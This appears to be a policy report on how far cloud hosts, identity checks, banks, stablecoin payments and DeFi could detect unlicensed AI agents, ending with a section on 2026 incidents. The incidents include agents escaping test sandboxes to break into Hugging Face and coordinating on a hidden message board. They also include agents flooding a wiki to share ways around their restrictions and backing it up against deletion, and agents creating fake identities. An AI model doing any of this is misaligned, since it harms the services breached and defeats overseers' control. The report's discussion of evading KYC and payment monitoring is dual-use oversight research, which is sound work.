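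|---|---|---|---|---|
| A language model | The developer, or a company that runs the model for customers | Not as a rule | Yes, a downloaded copy | Yes |
| A machine | A cloud firm, reseller or other host | Not in the United States; it varies elsewhere | Yes, a host abroad or the firm's own computer | Yes |
| A network connection | An internet provider | It varies by country | Yes, a provider in the firm's own country | Yes |
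| Accounts | Email, domain-name and marketplace companies | It varies by service | Usually, and an owner can open the account | Mostly |
| Customers in member states | The customer's staff | No | No | No |
| Money | The firm's payment company and the customer's bank | Yes, banks must | Only if the customer agrees to pay that way | Only in part |

The firm can replace the suppliers closest to the software, who could learn the most about what it is. The customer and the customer's bank are much harder to replace, but they deal with the firm and may never see any sign of the agent.

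### The model

A firm that uses a model through its developer's online service sends every instruction to the developer's servers. The developer could notice that one account writes to manufacturers all day and night, and close it. The translation firm runs a downloaded copy, so the developer sees none of this. Some companies run downloadable models for paying customers. Such a company could notice the agent, but the firm could then switch to a competitor or run the model on its own machine.

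The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that closed models are easier to monitor, while users of open models can remove the safeguards quickly and cheaply. The report also cites two outside estimates of how far the best open models trailed the best closed ones in 2025. The gap was about four months on a general index of ability and up to eight months on a measure of the length of tasks a model can complete.

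Someone who needs the newest capabilities may still have to deal with a developer, but a model eight months behind is probably good enough for laying out product manuals. A verifier can therefore count on developers as a touchpoint only for restrictions on agents that need the best models, and only while those models stay closed.

### Where the agent runs

An ordinary cloud firm rents out machines by the hour, so it knows who holds the account, how they pay and how much computing they use. It knows much less about what the machines are doing. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, point out that cloud firms compete on privacy, and that some sell computing in which the provider cannot see the customer's data. A provider can still count chip-hours and see how the chips are connected, which may help it tell training a model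 from running one. Neither would help it tell the translation agent from a chatbot on a shop's website. If the agent's model runs on another company's servers, the rented machine does so little work that it resembles any small web server.

A reseller buys capacity from a cloud firm and rents it to others. The cloud firm knows the reseller, but only the reseller knows the end customer. To address this, US officials proposed in 2024 to make American providers responsible for their foreign resellers. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), the proposal defined a foreign reseller as a foreign person with a formal business relationship with the US provider. That definition might not have covered a company that rents a machine from a reseller and rents it out again.

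An offshore host provides servers in a jurisdiction that does not apply or enforce the verifier's rules. Most such hosts are ordinary businesses that follow local law. The translation firm's host is one of them and would have no reason to think it was helping anyone evade anything.

A bulletproof host knowingly ignores complaints and official requests about its customers, which is often its main selling point. The term describes the host's behavior, not its location, so some of its machines may be in a member state until the authorities act. The host still needs other network companies to carry its traffic. Those companies can see how much it sends and receives, but usually can't tell which customer or what software is responsible. Websites can see which network a visit comes from, and websites and mail filters may refuse traffic from networks with a bad reputation.

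That is a drawback for a business that finds its customers by email. The translation firm has no reason to accept it, because the ordinary host in its own country already reports to nobody. Bulletproof hosting matters more for agents that provoke complaints, such as ones that commit fraud, since an ordinary host might remove them. There seems to be no public count of the agents on offshore or bulletproof hosts, so a verifier would not know how many it was missing there.

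If the firm runs the agent on a computer it owns, no hosting company is involved that could detect it. The firm's internet provider can see which networks the computer contacts and when, but encryption hides most of the content. Websites also have less to go on, since agents on users' own computers were harder to recognise in experiments by Fayolle and colleagues. Egan and Heim consider extending customer checks to hardware that companies use in-house, but only for computing on a scale that no small firm owns. They think the US government would probably need new legal authority to extend the checks in this way.

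### Why the 2023 proposal covered only very large customers

Egan and Heim proposed that the US government require compute providers, mainly cloud firms, to run KYC checks on customers who use more than a set amount of computing. The provider would identify the company, its directors and its ultimate owners, ask in general terms what the computing was for, and watch for changes in use. It would report customers who matched a high-risk profile, such as those with unclear funding or close links to a country of concern.

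One proposal would start the threshold at the amount of computing used to train models such as GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. A firm that spent $1,000 a month on servers would need more than 4,000 years to spend that much.

Egan and Heim set the threshold so high for several reasons. The most dangerous new capabilities were likely to appear first in the largest models, and companies that could afford such models could also afford the paperwork. Customers on that scale need thousands of chips and usually negotiate with a sales team, so the provider already knows them. Egan and Heim also expected most customers to be far above or far below the threshold, leaving few borderline cases. They argued that checking everyone would burden the industry and collect too much information to be useful.

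These are good reasons if the aim is to find companies that train frontier models. But almost every agent a verifier might look for would be run by one of the many customers far below the threshold. Egan and Heim's proposal does not cover the computing needed to run models, although they say governments might oversee it later.

They do mention agents in a footnote. An AI system that behaved like a computer worm might try to rent computing power for copies of itself, so they call for measures to ensure that customers are legitimate legal entities. A check at the GPT-4 threshold would not serve that purpose, because running a copy takes far less computing power than training the system did.

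Banking also shows that a duty to check can exist for years with little effect. Egan and Heim recount that US regulators did not enforce banks' reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985, but so did customers' attempts to avoid it, such as splitting transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold. A verifier that counted every host with a legal duty to check as a participating service would therefore overestimate how much it could see.

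### What became of the US rule on foreign cloud customers

A different American plan would have covered small customers. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security published the proposal as *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). Before it appeared, Egan and Heim suggested combining the two ideas, with a light check for every cloud customer and a thorough one above their threshold.

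*Department of Commerce "Know Your AI Customer Rule" Must Protect Privacy*, by the digital-rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, describes the information providers would have had to collect on each foreign customer, including a name, address, phone number, payment card or cryptocurrency wallet, and the IP address and time of every visit to the account. If the translation firm had rented an American server, an investigator could have used this information to find one of its owners, but it would not have shown that the server was running an agent. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who might be training large models useful for cyberattacks, but the firm does not train models.

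The group supported the aim but objected that providers would have had to ask Americans for proof too, to tell them from foreign customers. It also argued that some of the reports would break a US law that protects customer records. Akin's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* reports that some other commenters expected well-meaning AI developers to move to providers outside the United States to avoid the identity checks. Trade bodies also commented, including one whose members are mostly small and medium-sized businesses, according to i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024). Small hosts might find an identity programme especially expensive, since much of the cost doesn't depend on how many customers they have.

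The warning about customers leaving matters most for verification. Law-abiding customers who dislike paperwork might leave along with the ones a verifier wants to find, so the verifier could infer little from a departure about who was breaking a rule. Egan and Heim partly answered this for very large customers by pointing out that the United States dominates cloud computing and could withhold advanced chips from countries that refused to cooperate. That threat does less to stop a customer who needs one modest server, because such servers are available almost everywhere.

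There is no sign of a final rule, although Akin expected one. The consultation closed on 29 April 2024, and two years later Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* still listed the government as processing the responses. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an earlier entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, also lists the rule as proposed but not enacted.

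The Commerce Department has since regulated remote computing through export controls on chips. A rule published in January 2026 made some chip exports to China conditional on the recipient using KYC procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. A much broader rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will give companies based in China, Macau and certain other countries access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that amount at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips.

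The November rule would help a verifier deal with resellers. It can cover services supplied through intermediaries, so data centres may have to learn about their customers' customers, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that a supplier must treat a data centre's refusal or inability to provide enough information as a warning sign. Most of the arrangements described so far do not treat missing information this way.

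The November rule's scale makes it of little use against individual agents. A server with eight H100 chips, which is more than the translation firm is likely to need, has only about 1% of the computing power at the rule's threshold. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) still calls the threshold "notably low", because the previous administration's rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence. The November rule also concerns where customers are based, and data centres need not ask whether customers run agents. WilmerHale questions whether the department has the legal authority for the whole rule, since a bill that would have granted such authority has not become law.

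Some critics oppose extending KYC duties. Cato Institute's *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use* accepts them in narrow cases, such as early access to the most advanced systems, but argues that broad duties would discourage speech and innovation and create privacy risks. It also doubts that companies or regulators could separate risky computer-security work from routine work. A host asked to find prohibited agents would face much the same difficulty. A light identity check on every customer avoids this difficulty because the host doesn't have to judge what anyone is doing, but for the same reason it reveals little about agents.

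### Whether identity checks stop an agent that acts alone

So far the customer has been a firm whose owners can show their passports, but an agent with no person behind it has none. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* tested how much of an obstacle this was, as part of a set of 20 evaluations of the skills an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet.

In one evaluation, a model had to open an account with a cloud provider and pass simulated checks by email and text message. In another, it had to pass a simple KYC check by submitting a selfie and a matching photograph of an invented identity document. The models were good at using cloud providers' websites, renting machines of the right size and handling cryptocurrency. They failed the KYC check completely, and some of the identity cards they submitted were crude drawings. AISI concluded that such models would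 have great difficulty using the traditional financial system "without human enablers".

The result suggests that identity checks were a barrier at banks, but not at services that asked only for a working email address and phone number. AISI did not expect the barrier to last. It predicted that later models would do substantially better on the KYC test, because image generation had already improved by the time of publication.

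AISI's later Trends Report shows rapid progress on the wider set of skills. On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models succeeded more than 60% by the summer of 2025. AISI mentions KYC checks among the skills tested, but the combined figure doesn't show how much of the rise came from them. AISI also warns that the tasks are simplified and that models were unlikely to copy themselves successfully in real conditions.

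There appears to be no newer public result for the KYC test alone. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, agents built on two 2026 models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and some of those actions involved creating fake identities (Jungco, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*). This is weak evidence about banks, because inventing a person is easier than passing a document check in that person's name. Still, the models that failed the KYC test completely in 2025 are now well over a year old, so a verifier should not assume that newer models would fail too.

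An agent can try to pass a biometric check by submitting a picture of someone who doesn't exist, as in AISI's test. Whether that works depends on how good the picture is and how carefully the service checks it. ITPro's trade-press article *Your customers just gave a bot access to their wallet* argues that an agent fails every biometric check by definition, because it has no face. This is true of an agent that presents itself as an agent.

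### When a person acts for the agent

An agent doesn't need to pass an identity check if a person passes it instead. The person shows a real document and a real face, and the service records a real name. Because all of this is genuine, a stricter check would give the same result. The check doesn't show that software will use the account afterwards.

The translation firm does this without deception. One of the four owners opened the merchant account in her own name, as owners of small firms do. ITPro describes the same gap in online shopping. When a customer's agent buys software, the payment clears and nothing looks suspicious, but the seller doesn't know who authorised the agent or what it was allowed to buy.

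An agent with no principal would have to find a person willing to help, perhaps for money and perhaps without knowing that they were helping an AI. If that person only opens the account, the service may still detect the agent later from its behavior. If the person also does the typing and clicking, the classifiers described earlier would correctly identify the visitor as human.

Human helpers want to be paid and are slow, and an agent that takes thousands of actions a day can't pass each one through a helper. But a helper can easily open an account, because that happens only once. The helper is also a witness whom police can question, and a court can fine her. This helps a verifier mainly when the helper lives in a member state, and only after someone has found her.

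### Customers and money

The firm cannot replace its customers in member states, because selling to them is the breach, so every breach involves at least one person or company there. But a purchasing clerk who buys a manual has no duty to ask who or what wrote it, and is unlikely to wonder about that when the work is good.

Payment is more promising, because banks already have to identify their customers. Even if the firm's payment company reports to nobody, the manufacturer's bank can see where the money goes. The firm could ask for cryptocurrency, which people can receive without registering or identifying themselves (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*), though a small manufacturer might refuse to pay that way.

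The bank would still see only a payment for translation to a company that sells translation. Checking the payee against a register of licensed agent operators would not help, because translation firms that employ people would not be on it either. The customer is the party most likely to have other evidence that an agent did the work.

These differences affect which services a verifier should try to recruit. If nine of every ten hosts take part, the firm can still use the tenth. But if every bank that serves manufacturers in member states takes part, a firm that accepts bank transfers will deal with at least one of them, whichever customers it chooses. The reachable share (the share of rule-breakers whose agents touch at least one participating service) therefore depends more on whether the hard-to-avoid services join than on how many services join.

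Customers and payments are hard to avoid only for rule-breakers that sell something, and a state spying on a ministry sells nothing. An agent outside its developer's control has no owner to rent a machine or open a bank account for it, so checks by hosts and banks are more likely to hinder it than to hinder the firm. It may still get around them by using computers it has broken into or by persuading someone to help.

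## What do cryptocurrency payments hide, and what do they leave visible?

A stablecoin is a cryptocurrency token meant to keep the same value as an ordinary currency, usually the dollar. A firm that earns and spends stablecoins can do much of its business without a bank, which weakens one of the touchpoints the translation firm found hardest to avoid. But stablecoin payments, unlike bank transfers, leave a record that outsiders can read.

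The record is a blockchain, a ledger that many computers copy and check so that nobody can alter it unnoticed. Payments go from one address to another. An address is a string of characters derived from a cryptographic key, and whoever holds the matching secret key can spend the money there. A wallet is the software or device that stores the secret key.

### One payment from start to finish

Suppose the translation firm's agent looks up technical terms in an online glossary that charges five cents a search. The glossary accepts USDC, a dollar stablecoin the American company Circle issues. One of the firm's owners buys 200 USDC at an exchange and sends them to a wallet the agent controls.

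The glossary takes payment through x402, a protocol that lets software pay for things on the web. Coinbase, an American exchange, incubated it with Cloudflare, and the Linux Foundation now oversees it. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* explains that the web's engineers reserved status code 402, "Payment Required", in 1997 for online payments that never became routine.

When the agent requests a search, the glossary's server replies with code 402 and a price. The agent's wallet signs an authorisation to pay five cents, and the agent repeats the request with it attached. A company called a facilitator checks the authorisation, submits it to the blockchain and pays the transaction fee. Months later, the glossary's owner sends her earnings to an exchange and sells them for dollars.

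The table assumes that both exchanges check who their customers are.

| Step | Who sees it, and what they see | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's owner buys 200 USDC | Her bank and the exchange see her name, the amount and the time | Her bank or the exchange |
| The exchange sends the tokens to the agent's wallet | The exchange sees her name and the wallet's address. Anyone can see two addresses, the amount and the time | The exchange, or Circle by freezing an address |
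| The agent pays for a search | The glossary sees the request and the payer's address. The facilitator sees the signed authorisation. Anyone can see two addresses, the amount and the time | The glossary or the facilitator, by refusing; Circle, by freezing an address |
| The glossary's owner sends her tokens to an exchange | The exchange sees her name and address. Anyone can see two addresses, the amount and the time | The exchange or Circle |
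| The exchange pays her in dollars | The exchange and her bank see her name, the amount and the time | The exchange or her bank |

The exchanges at both ends of this chain know their customers' names, but the payment in the middle shows only addresses. To identify who was behind the search, an investigator would have to trace the agent's address back to the exchange that funded it and get that exchange to name its customer. The exchange at the other end can name only the glossary's owner, who may not know of the firm. If the funding exchange is in the firm's own country, the verifier needs help from a government that did not join the agreement.

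Sometimes no exchange funded the agent's address, so no exchange can connect it to a person. This would happen if the firm's customers paid in USDC and the agent spent what it earned. The glossary's operator is best placed to notice that software is paying, but it sells to software and has no reason to object.

### What outsiders can learn from addresses

A public blockchain lets anyone see every payment, but it identifies the payer and recipient by numbers instead of names. The numbers stay the same from one payment to the next, so a patient reader can often work out which ones belong to the same owner.

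*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined x402 payments on Base, the blockchain that carries most of them, and found 491,587 paying addresses between September 2025 and June 2026. The 112 busiest addresses made just over half of all payments, so the market looked fairly broad. The researchers then grouped addresses that had received money from the same unusual source, or that shared a pattern of characters too improbable to be chance, and found that three operators accounted for more than half of the payments. They could name the largest operators because those operators advertised their receiving addresses in Coinbase's catalogue of x402 services.

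Tracing payments can also lead to a company that may know who funded a wallet. Three wallets made about 27 million payments to themselves, almost all in November 2025, and stopped within two seconds of each other. Their first money came from wallets belonging to two exchanges, Binance and Gate. The ledger doesn't show whose exchange accounts the money came from, but the exchanges may know, and a government with authority over them could ask.

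Grouping wallets by shared funding can mislead, though, because companies that provide wallets for their customers' agents often fund them all from one account. Hundreds of unrelated agents can then look as if they belong to one operator. Ling and colleagues therefore don't treat shared funding alone as proof of shared control.

### Why the ledger doesn't show whether an AI paid

A payment needs a valid signature, which looks the same whether a person clicked a button, a script ran on a schedule or a language model decided to buy something. The blockchain also doesn't show whether a payment used x402. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), a study of a public registry for agents, explains that x402's web messages never reach the blockchain. The payment looks like any other authorised transfer of USDC there.

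Payment patterns give little evidence about this either. Investigators looking for fake trading treat automation, identical amounts and high volume as suspicious, but Ling and colleagues point out that honest agents' payments have all three features, since an agent buying searches at a fixed price may make the same tiny payment thousands of times. Perfectly regular timing still suggests a script, but an agent that works to a schedule could pay just as regularly. Payments have no equivalent of the typing and pointer movements that revealed agents on websites.

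Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, tried to estimate the agents' share anyway, for the blockchain analytics company TRM Labs. The analysis started with $52.7 million in x402 payments on three blockchains since May 2025. About half of that disappeared after Hodge removed addresses that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. Two tests then looked for agents in the remaining $25.6 million:

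- The permissive test counted payers whose payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size.
- The strict test also required the pattern to last for months, and the payer to have joined a public agent registry or bought from more than one seller.

Between 0.6% and 7.5% of the money passed, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million over 16 months.

Both tests assume that an agent's purchases vary in price. The translation firm's agent buys the same five-cent search from the same glossary every day, so it would fail both tests and Hodge would count it as a script. Hodge acknowledges that the tests may miss agents like this. A script that pays varying prices could also be counted as an agent. Nobody has a list of real agents to check the results against, so the true share could lie outside the range.

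### How much agents spend

The companies that sell these payment tools publish much larger numbers. In February 2026, Coinbase launched Agentic Wallets, which users can fund so that an agent can spend, earn and trade. PYMNTS's *Coinbase Debuts Crypto Wallet Infrastructure for AI Agents* quotes the company as saying that x402 had already handled more than 50 million transactions.

A Circle executive told The National at an industry event in Bangkok that the company's marketplace had 9,000 agents able to pay each other by the end of June. Felix Fan, who runs the wallet company Trust Wallet, predicted that more than half of blockchain activity would pass through "AI terminals" within a few years. Fan has a commercial interest in this forecast, and it might include people who type their own instructions into an AI product.

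Transaction counts are a poor measure of demand because they cost almost nothing to inflate. The facilitator pays the fee, so a payer can circulate the same money repeatedly for free. Ling and colleagues estimate that fees for all 136.7 million payments in their study came to about $355,583, or a quarter of a cent each. In one case, a funder put $40 or $50 into each of 337 wallets. Those wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single hub, which sent the funder 98% of the money it received.

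Ling and colleagues classified 21% of the payments as fictitious, meaning that an address paid itself or the money never left a closed loop. Another 64% moved between linked addresses, but the researchers don't call these fake, because a wallet company's internal bookkeeping could look the same. The remaining 15% reached someone outside a known group. A classifier trained on hand-labelled examples classified 88% of the payers in that 15% as behaving like fake ones. The researchers warn, however, that the people who labelled the examples may have mistaken honest agents for fakes.

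Other attempts to exclude artificial payments also reduce the totals sharply. *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, published by a16z crypto, gives one month's figures from the data company Artemis. Because a16z crypto invests in cryptocurrency companies, it had little to gain from publishing a small number.

| Measurement | Payments covered | Total | After screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | Base, September 2025 to June 2026 | $44.1 million | Between $0.19 million and $20.3 million in independent demand |
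| Hodge | Three blockchains, from May 2025 | $52.7 million | $25.6 million in likely commerce, of which $0.15 million to $1.9 million appears to come from agents |
| a16z crypto | One 30-day period | $24 million reported, $3 million found on blockchains | $1.6 million |

Visa, which commissioned its own study with Artemis, counted $15.0 million in x402 payments by April 2026 after removing artificial and test payments. By August the figure was $19 million, and about 4,000 wallets accounted for about 90% of it, according to The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M*.

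Of these estimates, only Hodge's is meant to separate agents from ordinary scripts. It puts agents' recent spending at about $5,000 to $11,000 a month, which is closer to the strict test's figure than to the permissive one's. All the estimates cover only x402, so they miss agents that send USDC directly or trade tokens for profit. There seems to be no reliable count of those agents.

The small size of each payment also makes monitoring harder. Hodge notes that such payments fall below nearly every limit on value but exceed nearly every limit on number. A bank that looks for transfers over $10,000 would ignore five-cent payments for searches, while an alert for unusually frequent payments might go off constantly.

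### Payments with no company in between

The translation firm's agent uses an unhosted wallet, which is a cryptocurrency wallet whose keys the user holds, with no company in between. Anti-money-laundering law has difficulty with such wallets because it works by imposing duties on companies.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets the international standards, expects countries to regulate banks and virtual asset service providers (VASPs). VASPs are businesses that exchange, transfer or keep cryptocurrency for customers. They must identify their customers, report suspicious transactions and, under the Travel Rule, pass on the names of payer and payee with a transfer. When someone pays directly from one unhosted wallet to another, no VASP takes part, so nobody has these duties. US rules have made a similar distinction since 2013, when, according to Allen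 and colleagues, the Treasury's financial-crime unit classified businesses that exchange or administer virtual currency as money transmitters, but not people who merely use it.

An x402 payment does involve a company, the facilitator. But the facilitator only relays the payer's signed authorisation, and the money goes straight to the seller. Whether the facilitator counts as a VASP may depend on how each country reads the definition.

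FATF's *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (March 2026) calls direct transfers between unhosted wallets a key vulnerability. More than 250 stablecoins, together worth over $300 billion, were in circulation by mid-2025. FATF also cites an estimate by the analytics company Chainalysis that stablecoins made up 84% of illicit cryptocurrency volume in 2025, which doesn't mean that most stablecoin payments were criminal.

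Most illicit activity involving stablecoins takes place while they circulate between holders, after the issuer has sold them and before anyone redeems them, according to *FATF Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026), the Isle of Man Gambling Supervision Commission's summary of a report by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). FATF knows of cases in which people bought prohibited goods with stablecoins and never converted the stablecoins into ordinary money through a regulated company. It says data on how often people buy things this way, or pay each other directly, is still limited.

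As with websites, a verifier that watched the cooperating exchanges wouldn't know what share of agents' payments it was seeing. An unhosted wallet wouldn't be a sign of wrongdoing either, because many law-abiding people keep their own keys.

### The issuer's power to freeze tokens

USDC exists as entries in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that, in this case, records who holds how much. The contract lets Circle, the issuer, freeze the tokens at an address by adding that address to a deny-list. Some issuers can also destroy, or "burn", tokens.

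FATF recommends that countries require issuers to have such powers and to check the identity of anyone who redeems tokens for ordinary money. It also suggests allow-lists in some cases, so that only approved addresses can use a token. An allow-list that admitted only licensed agents and identified people would work much like a licensing system for payments. It would also require everyone who uses the token to register, including people who have never run an agent.

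An issuer can freeze tokens only if it built that power into the token's contract and someone identifies the right address while the tokens are still there. Knowing the holder's name isn't enough, because the issuer may have no record of who holds which address. The issuer also needs grounds, such as a court order or a sanctions listing. It would have no such grounds against an unlicensed agent that pays honestly for glossary searches, unless a government makes the licensing breach itself a reason to freeze.

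Circle nevertheless has unusual reach over agents' payments. Hodge found that 99.6% of x402 value moved in USDC, whichever host or country the agent worked from. The largest facilitator relayed 64% of the payments that Ling and colleagues counted on Base, but the researchers identified 30 facilitators, so a payer can switch fairly easily. Avoiding USDC is harder because almost all sellers currently ask for it. Circle's cooperation might therefore affect more agents than the cooperation of hundreds of websites.

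But Circle can't recognise an agent on the ledger any better than anyone else. It could give a verifier the names of people who redeem tokens, and stop payments from an address that the verifier had already identified. Stopping payments enforces a restriction but produces little new evidence, unless the owner complains and gives a name.

Issuers' power to freeze tokens also has limits. FATF warns that issuers may struggle to control tokens once they move from one blockchain to another. Some stablecoins have no central issuer that could freeze them, because users create them by depositing other cryptocurrency in an automatic contract. These are a small part of the market, most of which consists of dollar-backed tokens run by companies. Freezing also does little to someone who keeps small balances. If Circle froze the translation agent's wallet, the firm would lose at most 200 USDC.

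### Services that nobody runs

Decentralised finance (DeFi) offers trading, lending and other financial services through smart contracts instead of banks or exchanges. An agent can swap one token for another through such a contract, often without an identity check. Users had about $86.6 billion deposited in these contracts in May 2026, around 85% more than three years earlier.

FATF's *Targeted Report on Regulatory Challenges from Decentralised Finance (DeFi)* (2026), published in July, sorts DeFi arrangements by who controls them:

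- **Centralised.** Identifiable people have control or enough influence, for example because they can change the software or hold most of the voting tokens. FATF's standards apply to them.
- **Centralised, with controllers who are hard to identify.** The standards apply on paper. Where authorities can't enforce them, FATF advises treating the arrangement as unregulated in practice.
- **Truly decentralised.** Nobody has control or enough influence, and the standards don't apply.

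FATF's duties don't cover truly decentralised arrangements because they apply to people and companies that provide financial services as a business. FATF doesn't treat software, including a smart contract, as a virtual asset service provider (VASP). If nobody controls the contract, nobody can apply for a licence, check customers or pay a fine.

FATF suspects that fewer arrangements are truly decentralised than it appears, since many that advertise themselves as decentralised have people in control. A country can also regulate whoever runs the website through which most users reach a contract, if that person helps to provide the financial service. This should work better on people than on agents because, as FATF notes, nobody has to use the website, and software can deal with the contract directly.

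Few countries have put any of this into practice. In its July update on cryptocurrency regulation, FATF (2026) reports that 44 of 142 jurisdictions say their measures against financial crime apply to DeFi arrangements. Four require a licence or registration, and two have granted one. The DeFi report adds that only 26 of the 142 had assessed the risks, and 132 had not identified any arrangement on their territory that the standards cover, so at most ten had found anything to regulate. A verifier shouldn't expect reports from most of the 44, because they apparently have no DeFi service to supply them.

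A truly decentralised service has no operator who could agree to take part. But most of its transactions are on a public ledger, so a verifier can read the addresses and amounts without permission, although some contracts conceal even those. To learn the names behind the addresses, the verifier still needs information from the exchanges and other companies where people convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money. FATF expects these companies to become less useful as checkpoints if more people spend cryptocurrency directly.

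### Whether agents should hold cryptocurrency

*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) argues that access to cryptocurrency lets agents cause kinds of harm they could not cause with ordinary money. In a hypothetical example, an owner tells an agent to increase its holdings however it likes, and the agent sets up a smart contract that runs a pyramid scheme.

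The first kind of harm, autonomy, is that nobody may be able to remove the contract or return the victims' money, even after discovering the fraud. The second, anonymity, is that investigators may be unable to trace the contract to the agent, or even to tell that an agent wrote it. The third, automaticity, is that the agent can recruit help through a contract that automatically pays anyone who completes a task. Strangers can then work for the agent without trusting it or knowing what it is, and the contract could keep paying them after someone had shut the agent down.

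The real cases cited are less dramatic. An agent called Lobstar Wilde meant to tip someone $100 and sent tokens worth $450,000. Another, AIxbt, sent about $100,000 to an attacker who had slipped commands into its instructions. These cases support the claim that mistakes are hard to undo, but they are weak evidence for anonymity because people knew which agents were involved.

Marino and Juels present much of the opposing case themselves. Public ledgers can expose people who thought they were anonymous, exchanges can identify customers, and stablecoin issuers can freeze funds. Some contracts include a way to shut them down. Owners can also set limits that software enforces before any money moves. Coinbase's Agentic Wallets let a user cap an agent's spending per session and per payment. Other wallets require a second signature, which could come from a person.

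This reply is persuasive for licensed agents. If a licence required operators to declare every address their agents use, a verifier in any country could read each payment as it happened and check it against the licence, without relying on a bank or the operator's own records. This would be better evidence than a regulator usually gets about a company's spending. Operators might resist, because a competitor who learned the addresses could read the same payments.

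The reply is much weaker for an agent whose owner doesn't want it audited. Spending caps restrain only agents whose owners set them, and a declared address helps investigators find an undeclared one only if the two share a funder or pay each other. Marino and Juels propose monitoring blockchains for signs of undeclared agents, but Hodge's attempt to find agents among x402 payers suggests this would be very difficult from the ledger alone.

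It is also unclear how many agents need cryptocurrency. Allen and colleagues say its supporters have not yet shown with quantitative evidence that cryptocurrency serves agents better than centralised payment systems. They also treat the danger of unstoppable agents as an open research problem, because nobody yet knows which of the threats are realistic.

An executive at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance told The National that the company is proposing a "know your agent" scheme to governments. The scheme would set out how much authority a customer can delegate to an agent and when a person must step in. Binance could apply such rules to agents that trade through its customers' accounts, but not to an agent that keeps its own keys and never uses an exchange.

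## Who noticed when agents acted without permission in 2026?

In 2026, several AI companies, and some of the people their agents affected, disclosed cases in which an agent acted on a computer system without permission. The cases show which touchpoints detected an agent in practice, how long detection took, and whether anyone could tell whose agent it was. Nearly all the agents were in training or under test. The cases are more like that of the agent outside its developer's control than that of the translation firm, which knows what its agent is doing.

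| Where the agent acted | Who noticed first | How long it took | What linked it to a developer | Would an agent identity regime have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, a research agent, on its developers' cloud servers | The cloud host's firewall | Apparently noticed while it was happening | The alerts concerned the developers' own servers | No |
| Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face | Break-in from 11 July, public notice on 16 July | Hugging Face and OpenAI compared evidence on 20 July | Probably not, because the agents used other people's logins |
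| DSEwiki, a German site for programmers | The site's moderator | First edit on 24 May, deletions in June | Account names and network addresses, then OpenAI's admission | Perhaps, if the agents had signed and the site had checked |
| A Medicare portal in Australia | Apparently OpenAI | Access on 18 June, discovery in August, government told on 10 September | Apparently OpenAI's own records | Only if the portal had demanded an ID |
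| Three organisations' systems, during Anthropic's tests | Anthropic made the disclosure | Up to about three months | Anthropic was running the tests | Probably not, because the models were online by mistake |
| The UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests | The institute | It was already studying the runs | The institute had chosen the models | No |
| A cryptocurrency wallet on a test network | OpenAI | 91 days, from 26 June to 25 September | OpenAI's audit of earlier runs | No |

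### What the services saw

Hugging Face detected the attack without help. According to OpenAI, agents taking a cybersecurity test got onto the internet on 8 July and broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. They reached login credentials, some internal data and private code. Hugging Face contained the attack, reported it to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

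Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent system, without knowing which model powered it, and later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. People could hardly have produced that many events by hand over a weekend.

But Hugging Face could not see how many agents there were. Staff from the research nonprofit METR and from Redwood Research spent six days inside OpenAI examining records. From these, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. If a rule had limited how many copies of an agent could run, Hugging Face's evidence would have established the break-in but not the number of copies.

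In June, the moderator of DSEwiki also noticed agents on the site. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, and then agents added roughly 17,000 posts under more than 3,700 names, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). They used the site to pass each other answers and ways around their restrictions. When the moderator began deleting pages, the agents created backups.

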